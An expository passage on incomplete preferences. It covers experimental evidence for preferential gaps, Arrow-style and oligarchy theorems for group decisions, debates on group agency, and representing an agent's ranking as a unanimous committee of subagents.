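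Hedgers can violate certainty independence and still have complete preferences, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment. According to Halevy and colleagues, it measured how much people would pay to mix. Someone who mixes over a range of lotteries as a hedge benefits from mixing and should be willing to pay for it, while someone who mixes because she cannot rank the options need not be. Cettolin and Riedl also argue in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern. A hedger who gains only a few cents might still refuse to pay, so the test depends on detecting small gains.

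Halevy and colleagues worked out which choices people with complete preferences could make and counted the choices that fell outside those limits, rather than predicting how people with gaps in their preferences would behave. Their subjects, 218 students at the University of Toronto, looked at pairs of shapes and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Since everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, any gap must come from uncertainty about which one it is.

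In each of 12 rounds, a subject answered three questions. For the bet on the left shape, L, she chose a range of winning chances, which she could shrink to a single number. The computer then drew a lottery at random. She would receive the lottery if its chance of winning was above her range, the bet if it was below, and either with equal probability if it was inside. She then did the same for the bet on the right shape, R. Finally, she chose between L and R, or mixed them in any proportion.

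Suppose a participant gives a range from 45% to 55% for each of two bets. Her preferences then cannot be both complete and convex. Convexity means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third.

1. By including 55% in her range for L, she shows that an equal mixture of L and a 55% lottery is at least as good to her as the 55% lottery alone. The same holds for R.
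2. By convexity, an equal mixture of those two mixtures is also at least as good as the 55% lottery.
3. That final mixture is one quarter L, one quarter R and one half the 55% lottery. Exactly one of L and R wins, so its chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.275 = 0.525, whichever shape is larger.
4. She would therefore regard a 52.5% chance of the prize as at least as good as a 55% chance of it, which is absurd.

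More generally, if the tops of her two ranges are u_L and u_R, complete and convex preferences require that

½ × ((u_L + u_R)/2 + ½) ≥ the smaller of u_L and u_R.

The proof needs only a very weak form of transitivity. Halevy and colleagues also derive limits linking the ranges to the final choice. For example, someone who bets entirely on R must set the bottom of her range for R at 50% or higher. These limits allow for indifference and any hedging that convex preferences can describe.

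In 53% of rounds, subjects behaved as if they had a single probability for each shape and ranked everything. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and 43% of those rounds, or about one sixth of all rounds, contained a range that complete and convex preferences cannot explain. Among subjects who wanted to mix the two bets, indifference accounts for 32% of rounds and convex preferences for another 38%, which leaves 30% unexplained.

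Confusion and inattention explain little of this. When Halevy and colleagues excluded three easy rounds and the subjects who got any of them wrong, the share of rounds with unexplained ranges fell only from 17.5% to 14.5%. Subjects also spent longer adjusting their answers in the rounds that broke the limits, with a median of 39.6 seconds compared with 34.6 seconds in the other rounds.

Comparing two pairs of shapes helps to separate a missing ranking from indifference. One pair was squares, and the other was rectangles with almost the same areas. Subjects picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they were indifferent more often with the squares, giving exactly 50% for both bets in half the rounds, compared with only 18% of rounds with the rectangles. They gave a range in 32% of rounds with the squares and 54% with the rectangles.

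Most of the broken limits come from a mismatch between a subject's ranges and her final choice, and some mismatches are better evidence of a gap than others. For example, a subject who gives a range from 40% to 80% for R and then bets everything on R behaves as someone with a gap might. But one who gives a range from 55% to 80% and then mixes the bets equally seems to have made a mistake, since even the bottom of her range favours R. The one-sixth figure includes both kinds of mismatch and depends on the assumption that subjects considered each question separately.

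### How common and how large the gaps are

The share of people who show signs of a gap in their rankings depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as a gap. Several of the figures below come from Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier work.

| Sign of a possible gap | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Answering "I do not know", after which the experimenter chose | about 10% |
| Paying to put off choosing a headset | 35% |
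| Not knowing how to rank two simple gambles | 39% |
| Mixing that rules out completeness with certainty independence | about half |
| Randomizing over a range of prices or lotteries | 50–75% |
| Breaking the limits for complete and convex preferences | 73% |
| Not knowing how to rank gambles, some with hidden or complex payoffs | 76% |
| Marking at least one comparison "not sure" | 87% |

Most of these figures count anyone who showed the sign even once, so they rise with the number and difficulty of the questions. Halevy and colleagues found that 73% of subjects broke the limits in at least one round, but only 42% did so in three or more and 19% in five or more. The rates per question are more informative. For simple gambles, people report a gap in about 3% of comparisons, even though Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of the gambles because they seemed likely to produce gaps. For the shapes,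 the rate was about one sixth of rounds. The true rate could be higher, because a person with a gap can still choose in ways that complete preferences allow, or lower if many of the mismatches were mistakes.

The experiments with shapes also give a rough idea of how large the gaps in a ranking are. When subjects gave a range, it covered about 27 percentage points on average. For a 30-dollar prize, that is a difference of about 8 dollars in expected winnings, so a bonus of a dollar or two would often leave the choice unsettled. But this average includes ranges that hedging could explain and leaves out all the rounds in which subjects gave a single number, so it does not measure the typical gap across all choices.

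Ordinary people therefore seem to have gaps that cover a large part of the stakes, though in a minority of the simple choices studied. These gaps may be more common when options differ in several respects. Subjects reported more gaps between gambles with very different payoffs, and gave more ranges for rectangles, which they compared by both length and width. None of these experiments included choices between careers, though a legal career and a musical one differ in far more respects than two rectangles do.

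## How a group's decision rule leaves options unranked

John and David left two pairs of pizza toppings unranked partly because they disagreed and partly because each could object to any choice. If they had agreed to follow John's ranking, they would have ranked every topping. Which options a group ranks therefore depends on both its members and the decision rule that turns their rankings into one for the group.

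### Three rules for one committee

Suppose a committee of three trustees must choose one of three sites, A, B and C, for a library. Vera ranks them A, B, C from best to worst; Omar ranks them B, C, A; and Lena ranks them C, A, B. The table shows which site each trustee prefers in each pair, and which site the committee ranks higher under three rules.

| Pair | Vera | Omar | Lena | Unanimity | Majority | Vera as chair |
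|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | neither | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | neither | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | C | neither | C | A |

Under unanimity, the committee ranks no pair of sites, because at least one member disagrees with each possible ranking. Since no site ranks below another, all three are maximal, and the Maximization Rule permits choosing any of them.

Majority voting ranks every pair of sites, but in a circle: A above B, B above C, and C above A. The committee's preferences are complete, yet no site is maximal, because each loses to another. If the trustees vote on two sites first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, A beats B and then loses to C. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the site.

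The committee could instead adopt the ranking of its chair, Vera, whenever the trustees are not unanimous. This gives a complete and transitive order. But Vera is also a trustee, so the committee's ranking matches hers even when all three agree, and Omar's and Lena's preferences never affect it.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes his question as which procedures can derive a collective ordering from what we know about people's preferences. For a finite group with at least three options, Arrow showed that no procedure meets all of these conditions:

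- Unlimited domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete, transitive rankings that the members might have.
- Collective rationality: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every member strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each member ranks X against Y.
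- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the other members prefer.

Unanimity and majority voting both violate collective rationality, unanimity by leaving gaps and majority voting by producing circles. Following the chair violates non-dictatorship.

A points system violates independence. Suppose each trustee gives two points to her favourite site, one to the next and none to the last. Each site gets three points, so the committee ranks them equally. Omar then moves C to the bottom of his list, below A. A now has four points, B three and C two, so the committee ranks A above B, although no trustee has changed their mind about those two sites. Adding up the members' utilities would also rank every pair, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which their rankings do not record.

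### Allowing the group's ranking to be incomplete

*Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) suggests that Aumann's doubts about completeness apply, if anything, more strongly to groups than to individuals. One might naturally hope that a group could avoid dictatorship by leaving some pairs of options unranked.

A group's decision rule can leave options unranked, but Arrow's other conditions still restrict it severely. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept transitivity, unlimited domain, independence and the weak Pareto principle, and dropped completeness. He proved that every such group contains exactly one oligarchy, a set of members whose unanimous strict preferences become the group's, whatever everyone else thinks. Each oligarch also has a veto. If even one strictly prefers X to Y, the group cannot rank Y as at least as good as X.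 The group therefore leaves X and Y unranked when two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences between them.

A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. The next table shows how the trustees' ranking changes with the membership of the oligarchy.

| Oligarchs | What the committee ranks |
|---|---|
| Vera | A above B, B above C, A above C |
| Vera and Omar | B above C |
| Vera and Lena | A above B |
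| Omar and Lena | C above A |
| All three | nothing |

Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power and having a more complete ranking. If Vera and Omar are the oligarchs, for example, the committee ranks B above C, and Lena's opposite preference has no effect.

The proof relies on the lemma that if a set of members can get its way on one pair when everyone else opposes it, it can get its way on every pair. Suppose a set can put X above Y when everyone else ranks Y above X. Let its members rank X above Y and Y above Z, and let everyone else rank Y above both X and Z. The group puts X above Y because the set gets its way, and Y above Z because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it also puts X above Z. We have assumed nothing about how the other members rank X against Z, so by independence the set can always put X above Z. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

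Call a set of members decisive if it can get its way on every pair. The rest of the argument runs as follows.

1. By the weak Pareto principle, the whole group is decisive. Since the group is finite, it has a smallest decisive set, G.
2. Suppose that some members of G prefer X to Y and the rest of G do not. We want to show that the group cannot rank Y as at least as good as X.
3. Take a third option, W. Let the members of G who prefer X to Y put W between them, let the rest of G put W below both, and let everyone outside G prefer W to Y.
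4. Everyone in G prefers X to W, so the group does too. If the group also ranked Y as at least as good as X, it would have to prefer Y to W.
5. But only the rest of G prefer Y to W. They would have got their way against everyone else, so by the lemma they would be a decisive set smaller than G, which is impossible.
6. By independence, the position of W makes no difference to how the group ranks X and Y. Each member of G can therefore block Y in every case.

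The philosopher Allan Gibbard had reached a similar result in a paper he wrote around 1969 and published in 2014. He kept completeness and required only strict preference to be transitive. The result is again an oligarchy, but when two oligarchs disagree, the group counts the options as equally good.

The small-improvement test shows that Gibbard's version renames the gaps without removing them. Suppose every trustee is an oligarch and they disagree about A and B, so the committee is "indifferent" under Gibbard's version. Let A+ be site A with free parking, which every trustee prefers to A without it. If Omar still prefers B to A+, the committee is also "indifferent" between A+ and B, so it was not indifferent between A and B in the ordinary sense. Weymark notes that if no member is indifferent between any two options, both kinds of oligarchy have the same maximal options, so the new name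 does not change which options the group may choose.

If a rule must also treat all members alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark then strengthens the Pareto principle: the group prefers one option to another if at least one member strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and the group is indifferent if every member is. The unanimity relation, which John and David use to rank pizzas, is the only rule that satisfies this stronger principle, gives a transitive ranking, treats members equally and considers each pair separately.

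Gibbard thought this a poor way to run a large group, because "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto by letting "A is better than B" be true to a degree, such as the share of members who prefer A. One dissenter can then stop the claim from being completely true but cannot make it false. Whether this works depends on how degrees combine. If half the members prefer A to B and half prefer B to C, it is possible that nobody prefers A to C. Duddy and Piggins show that each oligarch regains a full veto if two partly true comparisons can never combine into a false one. Degrees also do little to help the trustees choose a site, since each comparison in their circle is true to degree two-thirds.

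A group can avoid oligarchy by giving up transitivity. Suppose a fourth trustee joins who ranks the sites as Vera does, and the committee ranks one site above another only if at least three trustees agree. No trustee has a veto, and no circle of three sites is possible. A circle would need nine votes, three for each comparison, but each trustee can support at most two of the comparisons, which gives at most eight votes. Three trustees put A above B, and three put B above C. Transitivity would then require the committee to rank A above C, but the trustees split two to two on that pair, so the committee leaves it unranked.

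### Groups that vote on connected propositions

Many groups vote on claims rather than rank options. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a three-member university committee that will give a junior academic tenure (a permanent post) if and only if the candidate is a good researcher and a good teacher. We can call the members Ruth, Sam and Tom.

| | Good researcher | Good teacher | Tenure |
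|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Sam | yes | no | no |
| Tom | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for tenure and rejects tenure. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The circle among the library sites is a special case of the same problem, because we can treat "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" as connected propositions.

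The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that it is unnatural to require a group to have a view on every proposition. In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List (2006) asked what happens without that requirement. They also allowed the group to be inconsistent, but required it to accept any proposition under consideration that follows from others it accepts. They kept three other conditions: the rule must work for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, the group must adopt its members' judgments when these are identical, and its judgment on each proposition must depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition.

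If the propositions are connected closely enough, only oligarchies meet these conditions. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what all the oligarchs accept. Propositions that strictly rank three or more options are connected closely enough, so the result also covers the ranking of library sites. Two claims and their conjunction are not connected closely enough, so for them Dietrich and List also need to assume that the group uses the same method for every proposition.

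Suppose Sam and Tom are the oligarchs on the tenure committee. They agree that the candidate should not get tenure but disagree about both research and teaching. The committee therefore refuses tenure without being able to say which condition the candidate failed to meet. If Ruth is also an oligarch, the committee reaches no verdict on tenure either.

Dietrich and List still get oligarchies when members may leave some propositions undecided, even if the group's verdict on a claim may also depend on how members judge its negation. Dropping the completeness requirement gives groups little extra freedom, though Gärdenfors may be right that completeness is an unreasonable demand. Dietrich and List think it would be better to let votes on some propositions determine the group's verdict on others.

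### Gaps, deadlocks and defaults

A group may fail to choose between two options without having a gap in its preferences. Suppose three households share a heating system run by firm A, and firm B offers to take over. Two households prefer B and one prefers A. If the households rank firms by unanimity, they have a gap because they don't all prefer the same firm.

If the three households have not yet voted, we cannot say whether they have a gap, because they might turn out to agree. They are like a person who has not yet worked out which of two careers she prefers, except that each household may already know what it wants.

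A deadlock is a failure to act. The households are deadlocked if A's contract has ended, winter is coming and they cannot settle on a supplier. A gap in the ranking need not lead to deadlock, since the households could toss a coin between A and B. A group can also be deadlocked when its ranking has no gaps, as the three library trustees could be under majority rule. They rank every pair of sites, but they could go on forever replacing each proposed site with one that a majority prefers.

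The households might also have a default, such as staying with A unless everyone wants B. If we count the default as the group's verdict, the group does rank A and B. Dietrich and List distinguish their oligarchies from oligarchies with a default, which reach a verdict on every proposition by using a fixed answer when the oligarchs disagree.

To an outsider, a default looks much like a gap. The households turn down B, and if B cuts its price slightly, they turn it down again because one household still objects. A group with a gap that follows the veto rule would do the same. The outsider could learn more by seeing what the households do when they start with B. If their default is always A, a single household could insist on going back to A. If they have a gap and follow the veto rule, they keep B. But they also keep B if their default is to keep whatever they have, so the outsider cannot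 tell these last two cases apart from how the households respond to offers to switch. The outsider would have to read the households' agreement, or wait until they had to choose without a current supplier.

A fixed default fills the gaps in a group's ranking, but it can also make the ranking circular when there are more than two options. Suppose Omar and Lena run the library committee without Vera and settle disagreements by the default order A, B, C. Both prefer C to A, so the committee ranks C above A. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the default puts A above B and B above C, which completes the circle.

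In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) considers groups whose members may themselves have incomplete preferences over lotteries. He shows that if such a group respects unanimous indifference and considers each pair of options separately, its ranking cannot be both complete and consistent with independence, the expected utility axiom about mixing lotteries, unless it counts all options as equally good. He therefore proposes two stages. The group first ranks one option above another only if several ways of weighing the members' interests agree. Where they conflict, the group uses a fallback that compares how each option fares on the weighing least favourable to it. The fallback always gives an answer, but it can violate independence. Someone who saw only the final choices could miss the gaps in the first stage.

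### Whether a group has preferences of its own

"The committee prefers A" may just be shorthand for the members' votes and the rule that combines them. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that some groups are agents in their own right, with attitudes that we cannot simply infer from their members' attitudes.

Their argument starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an agent if we can best explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. What it is made of does not matter. Pettit gives the example of a robot that detects its surroundings and adjusts its movements to set an object upright. A well-organised committee might qualify in the same way.

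In List and Pettit's discursive dilemma, the tenure committee could restore consistency by voting on research and teaching and accepting the conclusion that follows. Under this premise-based rule, the committee grants tenure even though most members oppose it. With three conditions instead of two, a committee can accept a conclusion that every member rejects. Another committee with the same opinions could vote directly on tenure and refuse it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on how it forms them, and that we need to treat the group as an agent to understand what it does.

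List and Pettit considered letting the group leave some questions open instead. As Moen explains, a group voting on k connected propositions is sure to be consistent if it accepts a proposition only with a majority larger than (k − 1)/k, or more than two-thirds for three propositions. They rejected this option because the group would often have no view. How strong this practical objection is depends on how often the group has to act. It does not show that a group with gaps in its views cannot be an agent, since a clarinettist who cannot rank law and music is still an agent.

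*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that List and Pettit's main argument is invalid. A group may believe what few of its members believe, and its verdict on one proposition may depend on their views about other propositions, but it does not follow that the group's attitudes are hard to predict from its members' attitudes. Anyone who knows how Ruth, Sam and Tom vote on research and teaching, and that they use the premise-based rule, can work out the committee's verdict on tenure.

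Moen objects instead that the argument assumes members vote sincerely. Suppose that Sam and Tom care most about refusing tenure and know how everyone will vote. To block tenure under the premise-based rule, Sam votes against the candidate's research, although he thinks it good, and Tom votes against the teaching. The committee refuses tenure, as it would in a direct vote on tenure. If Sam and Tom care most about the committee's reasons, they vote sincerely under the premise-based rule, and the candidate gets tenure. Moen expects them to support tenure in a direct vote too, to protect their views about the premises, so the result is the same. In each case, what the members care about determines the result under either rule, so attributing attitudes to the group adds nothing to the explanation.

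Moen's argument is weaker when members care about different things, because the rule can then change the outcome. Suppose Sam wants to refuse tenure and Tom cares about the reasons. Under the premise-based rule, Sam votes no on both premises and Tom votes honestly. The committee decides that the candidate is not a good researcher and refuses tenure. Under a direct vote, if Tom supports tenure, as Moen expects of someone who cares about reasons, he and Ruth outvote Sam and the candidate gets tenure. Even so, we can explain both results by what the members want and the rule they face, without supposing that the committee has a mind of its own.

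Strategic voting can also lead a group to accept something that none of its members believes. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen imagines a political party whose members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Most of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, so they vote against the claim about warming to avoid having to support those policies. Someone who treated the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence would expect it to accept the claim. We can explain why the party rejects it only by looking at what its members want.

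Members can also create the appearance of a gap by voting strategically. Offered mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, in that order, in exchange for their cheese pizza, John and David end up with pepperoni if both vote sincerely. But if David knows which offers are coming, he can veto mushroom, even though he prefers it to cheese. If John votes sincerely, they accept anchovy next, and David can then veto pepperoni and keep anchovy, which he likes better. An outsider who saw the pair refuse to exchange cheese for mushroom might infer that they cannot rank the two, when both men prefer mushroom. John could also vote strategically, vetoing anchovy and waiting for pepperoni, and the pair would then have turned down two toppings that both men prefer to cheese.

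List and Pettit recognised that members might vote tactically, and suggested that groups could encourage members to approve of honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's sincere opinions, want one another's approval, and give it to those who vote honestly. The last condition is doubtful when a majority gets what it wants by voting tactically. His objection is strongest for groups whose members have much at stake and can predict one another's votes. It is weaker where members mainly want the group to reach the right answer, as they might on a scientific panel.

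A defender of group agents could also reply that people may have strategic parts too. Moen considers a woman who denies that emissions cause warming because she does not want to consume less. If she still counts as an agent, perhaps the political party should too. Moen answers that her self-deception does not involve smaller agents inside her with their own beliefs and plans, whereas the party's members are separate agents. Rovane (2014) distinguishes people from groups less sharply. She argues that rational unity must always be achieved, and that a group, a whole person or a part of a person can achieve it.

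## Describing one agent as a unanimous committee

Suppose Nora eats alone and ranks the five pizza toppings as John and David rank them together. She puts sausage first and cheese last, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and doesn't rank anchovy against either pepperoni or mushroom. We can still describe her ranking as the unanimity relation of two subagents, one with John's ranking and one with David's. Every transitive ranking has a committee representation like this, however many gaps the ranking has.

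### Why every transitive ranking has a committee

The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every transitive incomplete ranking has at least one completion. In 1941, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller showed that the completions of a ranking all agree on exactly the comparisons that the ranking contains. They considered rankings without ties, but the result also holds when an agent is indifferent between some options.

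The proof fills one gap at a time.

1. Take two options, X and Y, that Nora leaves unranked, and put X above Y. Transitivity then requires us to put every option that is at least as good as X above every option that Y is at least as good as.
2. These additions cannot contradict her existing ranking. Suppose we had put A above B, although she already ranked B at least as good as A. She would then rank Y at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, and A at least as good as X. By transitivity she would rank Y at least as good as X, but we assumed a gap between them.
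3. If any gaps remain, repeat the process. With a finite number of options it ends in a completion that puts X above Y.
4. Start again, this time putting Y above X. The process ends in a second completion, which disagrees with the first about X and Y.

Every completion keeps Nora's strict preferences and indifferences, and for each gap at least two completions disagree. If each completion is a subagent, the subagents agree on everything Nora ranks and on nothing else. When there are infinitely many options, the process may never end. The completions still exist by Szpilrajn's theorem, but the theorem relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so we may have no way to write one down.

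For Nora's toppings, a single step is enough. If we put mushroom above anchovy, pepperoni must go above anchovy too, because she prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The result is John's ranking. If we put anchovy above pepperoni, anchovy must also go above mushroom, which gives David's.

The theorem has a simple converse, which is that unanimous agreement among complete, transitive rankings is always transitive. If every subagent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every subagent ranks A at least as high as C. A unanimous committee therefore cannot represent the coffee drinker whose preferences about sugar are cyclic.

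### How many subagents a ranking needs

Nora's ranking has five completions, but two of them, John's and David's, are enough to reproduce it. The order dimension of a ranking is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreement reproduces it. A complete ranking has an order dimension of one. Nora's has an order dimension of two, because a single complete ranking would leave no gaps, and John's and David's disagree on exactly the pairs she leaves unranked.

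Some rankings need more subagents. Suppose a man can receive one of six gifts: coffee, tea, cocoa, or any two of these together. He prefers each pair to either drink in it and has no other preferences among the gifts. For example, he does not rank coffee against the pair of tea and cocoa.

To reproduce that gap, some subagent must rank coffee above tea and cocoa together. Every subagent must also share the man's own preferences, so this one ranks coffee and cocoa together above coffee alone, and tea and cocoa together above tea alone. It must therefore rank coffee and cocoa together above tea, so reproducing the gap between tea and the other two drinks requires a second subagent. By the same reasoning, the gap for cocoa requires a third.

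Three subagents are also enough:

| Rank | Coffee subagent | Tea subagent | Cocoa subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee and tea | tea and cocoa | tea and cocoa |
| 2 | coffee and cocoa | coffee and tea | coffee and cocoa |
| 3 | coffee | tea | cocoa |
| 4 | tea and cocoa | coffee and cocoa | coffee and tea |
| 5 | cocoa | cocoa | tea |
| 6 | tea | coffee | coffee |

All three rank each pair above both of its drinks and disagree about every other comparison, so the order dimension is three. Mathematicians call this the standard example. In its general form, with n single items and n bundles that each leave out one item, the order dimension is n.

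Some rankings need far more subagents than others with the same number of options. Ten different goods make 1,024 possible baskets, counting the empty one. If a person prefers one basket to another only when it contains everything in the other and more, ten subagents can represent her ranking, each caring most about a different good. But a ranking of 1,024 options that follows the pattern of the standard example needs 512 subagents. Finding the smallest committee can also be difficult. A fast method exists for checking whether two subagents are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three are enough is an NP-complete problem, a type for which nobody knows a fast general method.

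Most of a person's choices can probably be described with far fewer than 512 subagents, since people tend to judge options by a limited number of features. But this is a claim about human preferences, and the completion theorem does not support it.

### Wentworth's committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth used order dimension to argue that we can model any consistent preferences as a committee of subagents, each with a veto. He pictured each option as a point in a space with one dimension per subagent. The option's position along a dimension is that subagent's utility for it. The agent accepts a trade only if it lowers no subagent's utility.

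His own pizza example has four options: plain, with mushroom, with pepperoni, and with both. One subagent wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. The agent will exchange a plain pizza for any other, and a pizza with one topping for the pizza with both, but it will not exchange mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom.

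We could also represent these preferences with one of their completions. Wentworth objected that this treats the missing preference between mushroom and pepperoni as one we have yet to discover. Some systems tend to stay where they are, and he wanted a description that captures this.

Wentworth was especially interested in path dependence. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. If we describe the options only as cities, his preferences contradict each other. Wentworth's solution is to split an option in two when preferences depend on how the agent reached it. If we split both cities, the traveller has four options and two preferences: New York over Boston via Washington, and Boston over New York via Philadelphia. He never has to compare options on different routes, so he has no preference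 between them.

Two subagents can represent this ranking. One puts both Washington options above both Philadelphia options, while the other does the reverse, and they agree about the order within each route:

| Rank | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York via Washington | Boston via Philadelphia |
| 2 | Boston via Washington | New York via Philadelphia |
| 3 | Boston via Philadelphia | New York via Washington |
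| 4 | New York via Philadelphia | Boston via Washington |

The first subagent would rather have come from Washington, and the second would rather have come from Philadelphia. The traveller need not have either wish. We gave the subagents these opinions only so that they would disagree about the comparisons he never makes.

Wentworth called preferences consistent if they contain no cycles. This condition is weaker than transitivity, since an agent could prefer A to B and B to C without ranking A against C. He therefore defined an agent as preferring A to C whenever a chain of preferences leads from C up to A. This definition is harmless for an agent that will trade C for B and then B for A, but it misdescribes an agent that refuses to trade C for A directly.

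He suggested that a committee could replace a single utility function in almost any model of behaviour, including models of people and markets. He also thought the argument gave a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain competing subagents. If we could calculate a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in their brain, he would bet on finding something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to one.

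Wentworth's argument did not cover uncertainty. He conjectured that a committee of expected utility maximizers could represent any path-dependent system that does not waste resources under uncertainty, and called this a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved a related problem in which the probabilities are known.

### Unanimity over lotteries

The completion theorem applies to lotteries as well as pizzas, but it leaves open how the subagents evaluate risk. Some completions of a person's ranking of lotteries might violate expected utility theory even if her own preferences satisfy most of its axioms. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, identified when every subagent can be an expected utility maximizer. For a finite set of outcomes, their axioms are:

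- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ at every step of two sequences of lotteries that converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

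p ≽ q if and only if EUᵤ(p) ≥ EUᵤ(q) for every u in U.

Here EUᵤ(p) is the expected utility of p according to u. This representation is called expected multi-utility. If U contains only one function, or only functions that rank all lotteries the same way, it reduces to ordinary expected utility. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who mentioned it without working out the details.

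The proof is geometric. Exchanging q for p moves probability from some outcomes to others, such as from mushroom to pepperoni. Independence implies that whether the agent accepts such a shift does not depend on its size or on the rest of the lottery. Transitivity implies that two acceptable shifts combine into another acceptable shift, and continuity implies that the limit of a sequence of acceptable shifts is also acceptable. The acceptable shifts therefore form a closed convex cone, a shape like an ice cream cone that extends forever from its tip.

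Any closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through its tip. We can describe each half-space by assigning a number to each outcome. A shift lies in the half-space if it does not lower the expected value of those numbers. The numbers are a utility function, and the utility functions for all the half-spaces make up the set U.

More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a subagent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change how the subagent ranks lotteries. Adding a subagent whose utilities are a weighted sum of the others', with no negative weights, also leaves the preferences unchanged, because the new subagent ranks p at least as high as q whenever all the others do. The set U is unique in the sense that any two sets representing the same preferences expand to the same larger set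 when we add every function that we can build from their members by these operations and by taking limits.

These results depend partly on how many outcomes there are. Dubra and colleagues had left open whether their characterization holds when each lottery has finitely many outcomes from an arbitrary set. Leonetti showed that it holds if the set is finite or countably infinite, like the whole numbers. It fails for uncountable sets, such as all the points on a line, although a different continuity axiom can restore it.

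The theorem does not settle Wentworth's conjecture. It takes the probabilities as given and assumes independence, whereas he hoped to derive a committee from the requirement that an agent not waste resources.

### What a ranking reveals about its committee

Suppose we represent Nora's ranking of toppings with one subagent that has David's utilities and another that has John's. We then add a third, which ranks mushroom below anchovy and anchovy below pepperoni, and agrees with the others about cheese and sausage. Her ranking stays the same, because all three subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom and the first two still disagree about anchovy. From this ranking alone, we cannot tell whether she has two subagents or three.

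If we also know how she ranks lotteries, the answer depends on the third subagent's utilities. Here are two possibilities that give the same order of toppings.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's subagent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| John's subagent | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Averaging subagent | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Evenly spaced subagent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

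The averaging subagent's utilities are halfway between David's and John's, so adding it cannot change Nora's ranking of any lotteries. Adding the evenly spaced subagent can change her ranking of some. On a scale where cheese is 0 and sausage is 4, pepperoni scores exactly 1 more than mushroom in any weighted average of David's and John's utilities, but 2 more for the evenly spaced subagent.

To see why this matters, compare mushroom for certain with a coin toss between pepperoni and cheese.

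| Expected utility | Mushroom | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| David's subagent | 1 | 1 |
| John's subagent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Averaging subagent | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Evenly spaced subagent | 1 | 1.5 |

If Nora's committee has only David's and John's subagents, she prefers mushroom to the coin toss, because one subagent is indifferent and the other prefers mushroom. The averaging subagent also prefers mushroom. But the evenly spaced subagent prefers the coin toss, so adding it to the committee gives Nora a preferential gap instead.

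We can therefore learn much more from her preferences over lotteries than from her ranking of toppings. If David's and John's subagents together represent those preferences, every finite committee that represents them must include both subagents' utility functions, up to scale and an added constant. Any other member's utility function must lie between these two. But even a complete record of her preferences over lotteries would not show whether the averaging subagent exists.

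Under unanimity, two committees can agree on every comparison without having any member's ranking in common. The three library trustees rank no pair of sites, because Vera's order is A, B, C, Omar's is B, C, A, and Lena's is C, A, B. A committee of two with the orders A, C, B and B, C, A also ranks no pair, and so does one with the orders B, A, C and C, A, B, although these two committees share no ranking. An observer who knew only that a person could not rank any two of A, B and C would have no grounds for attributing one of these committees to her rather than another.

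### Whether the subagents explain anything

Some readers of *Why Subagents?* worried that if we can describe any agent with gaps as a committee, calling Nora a committee seems to add nothing to saying that she has gaps. People who say that the mind has parts usually mean something more substantial.

Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a serious constraint. He compared it to the fact that moving an electron from one point to another in an electric field takes the same energy along every path. Most fields that we could describe mathematically do not have this property.

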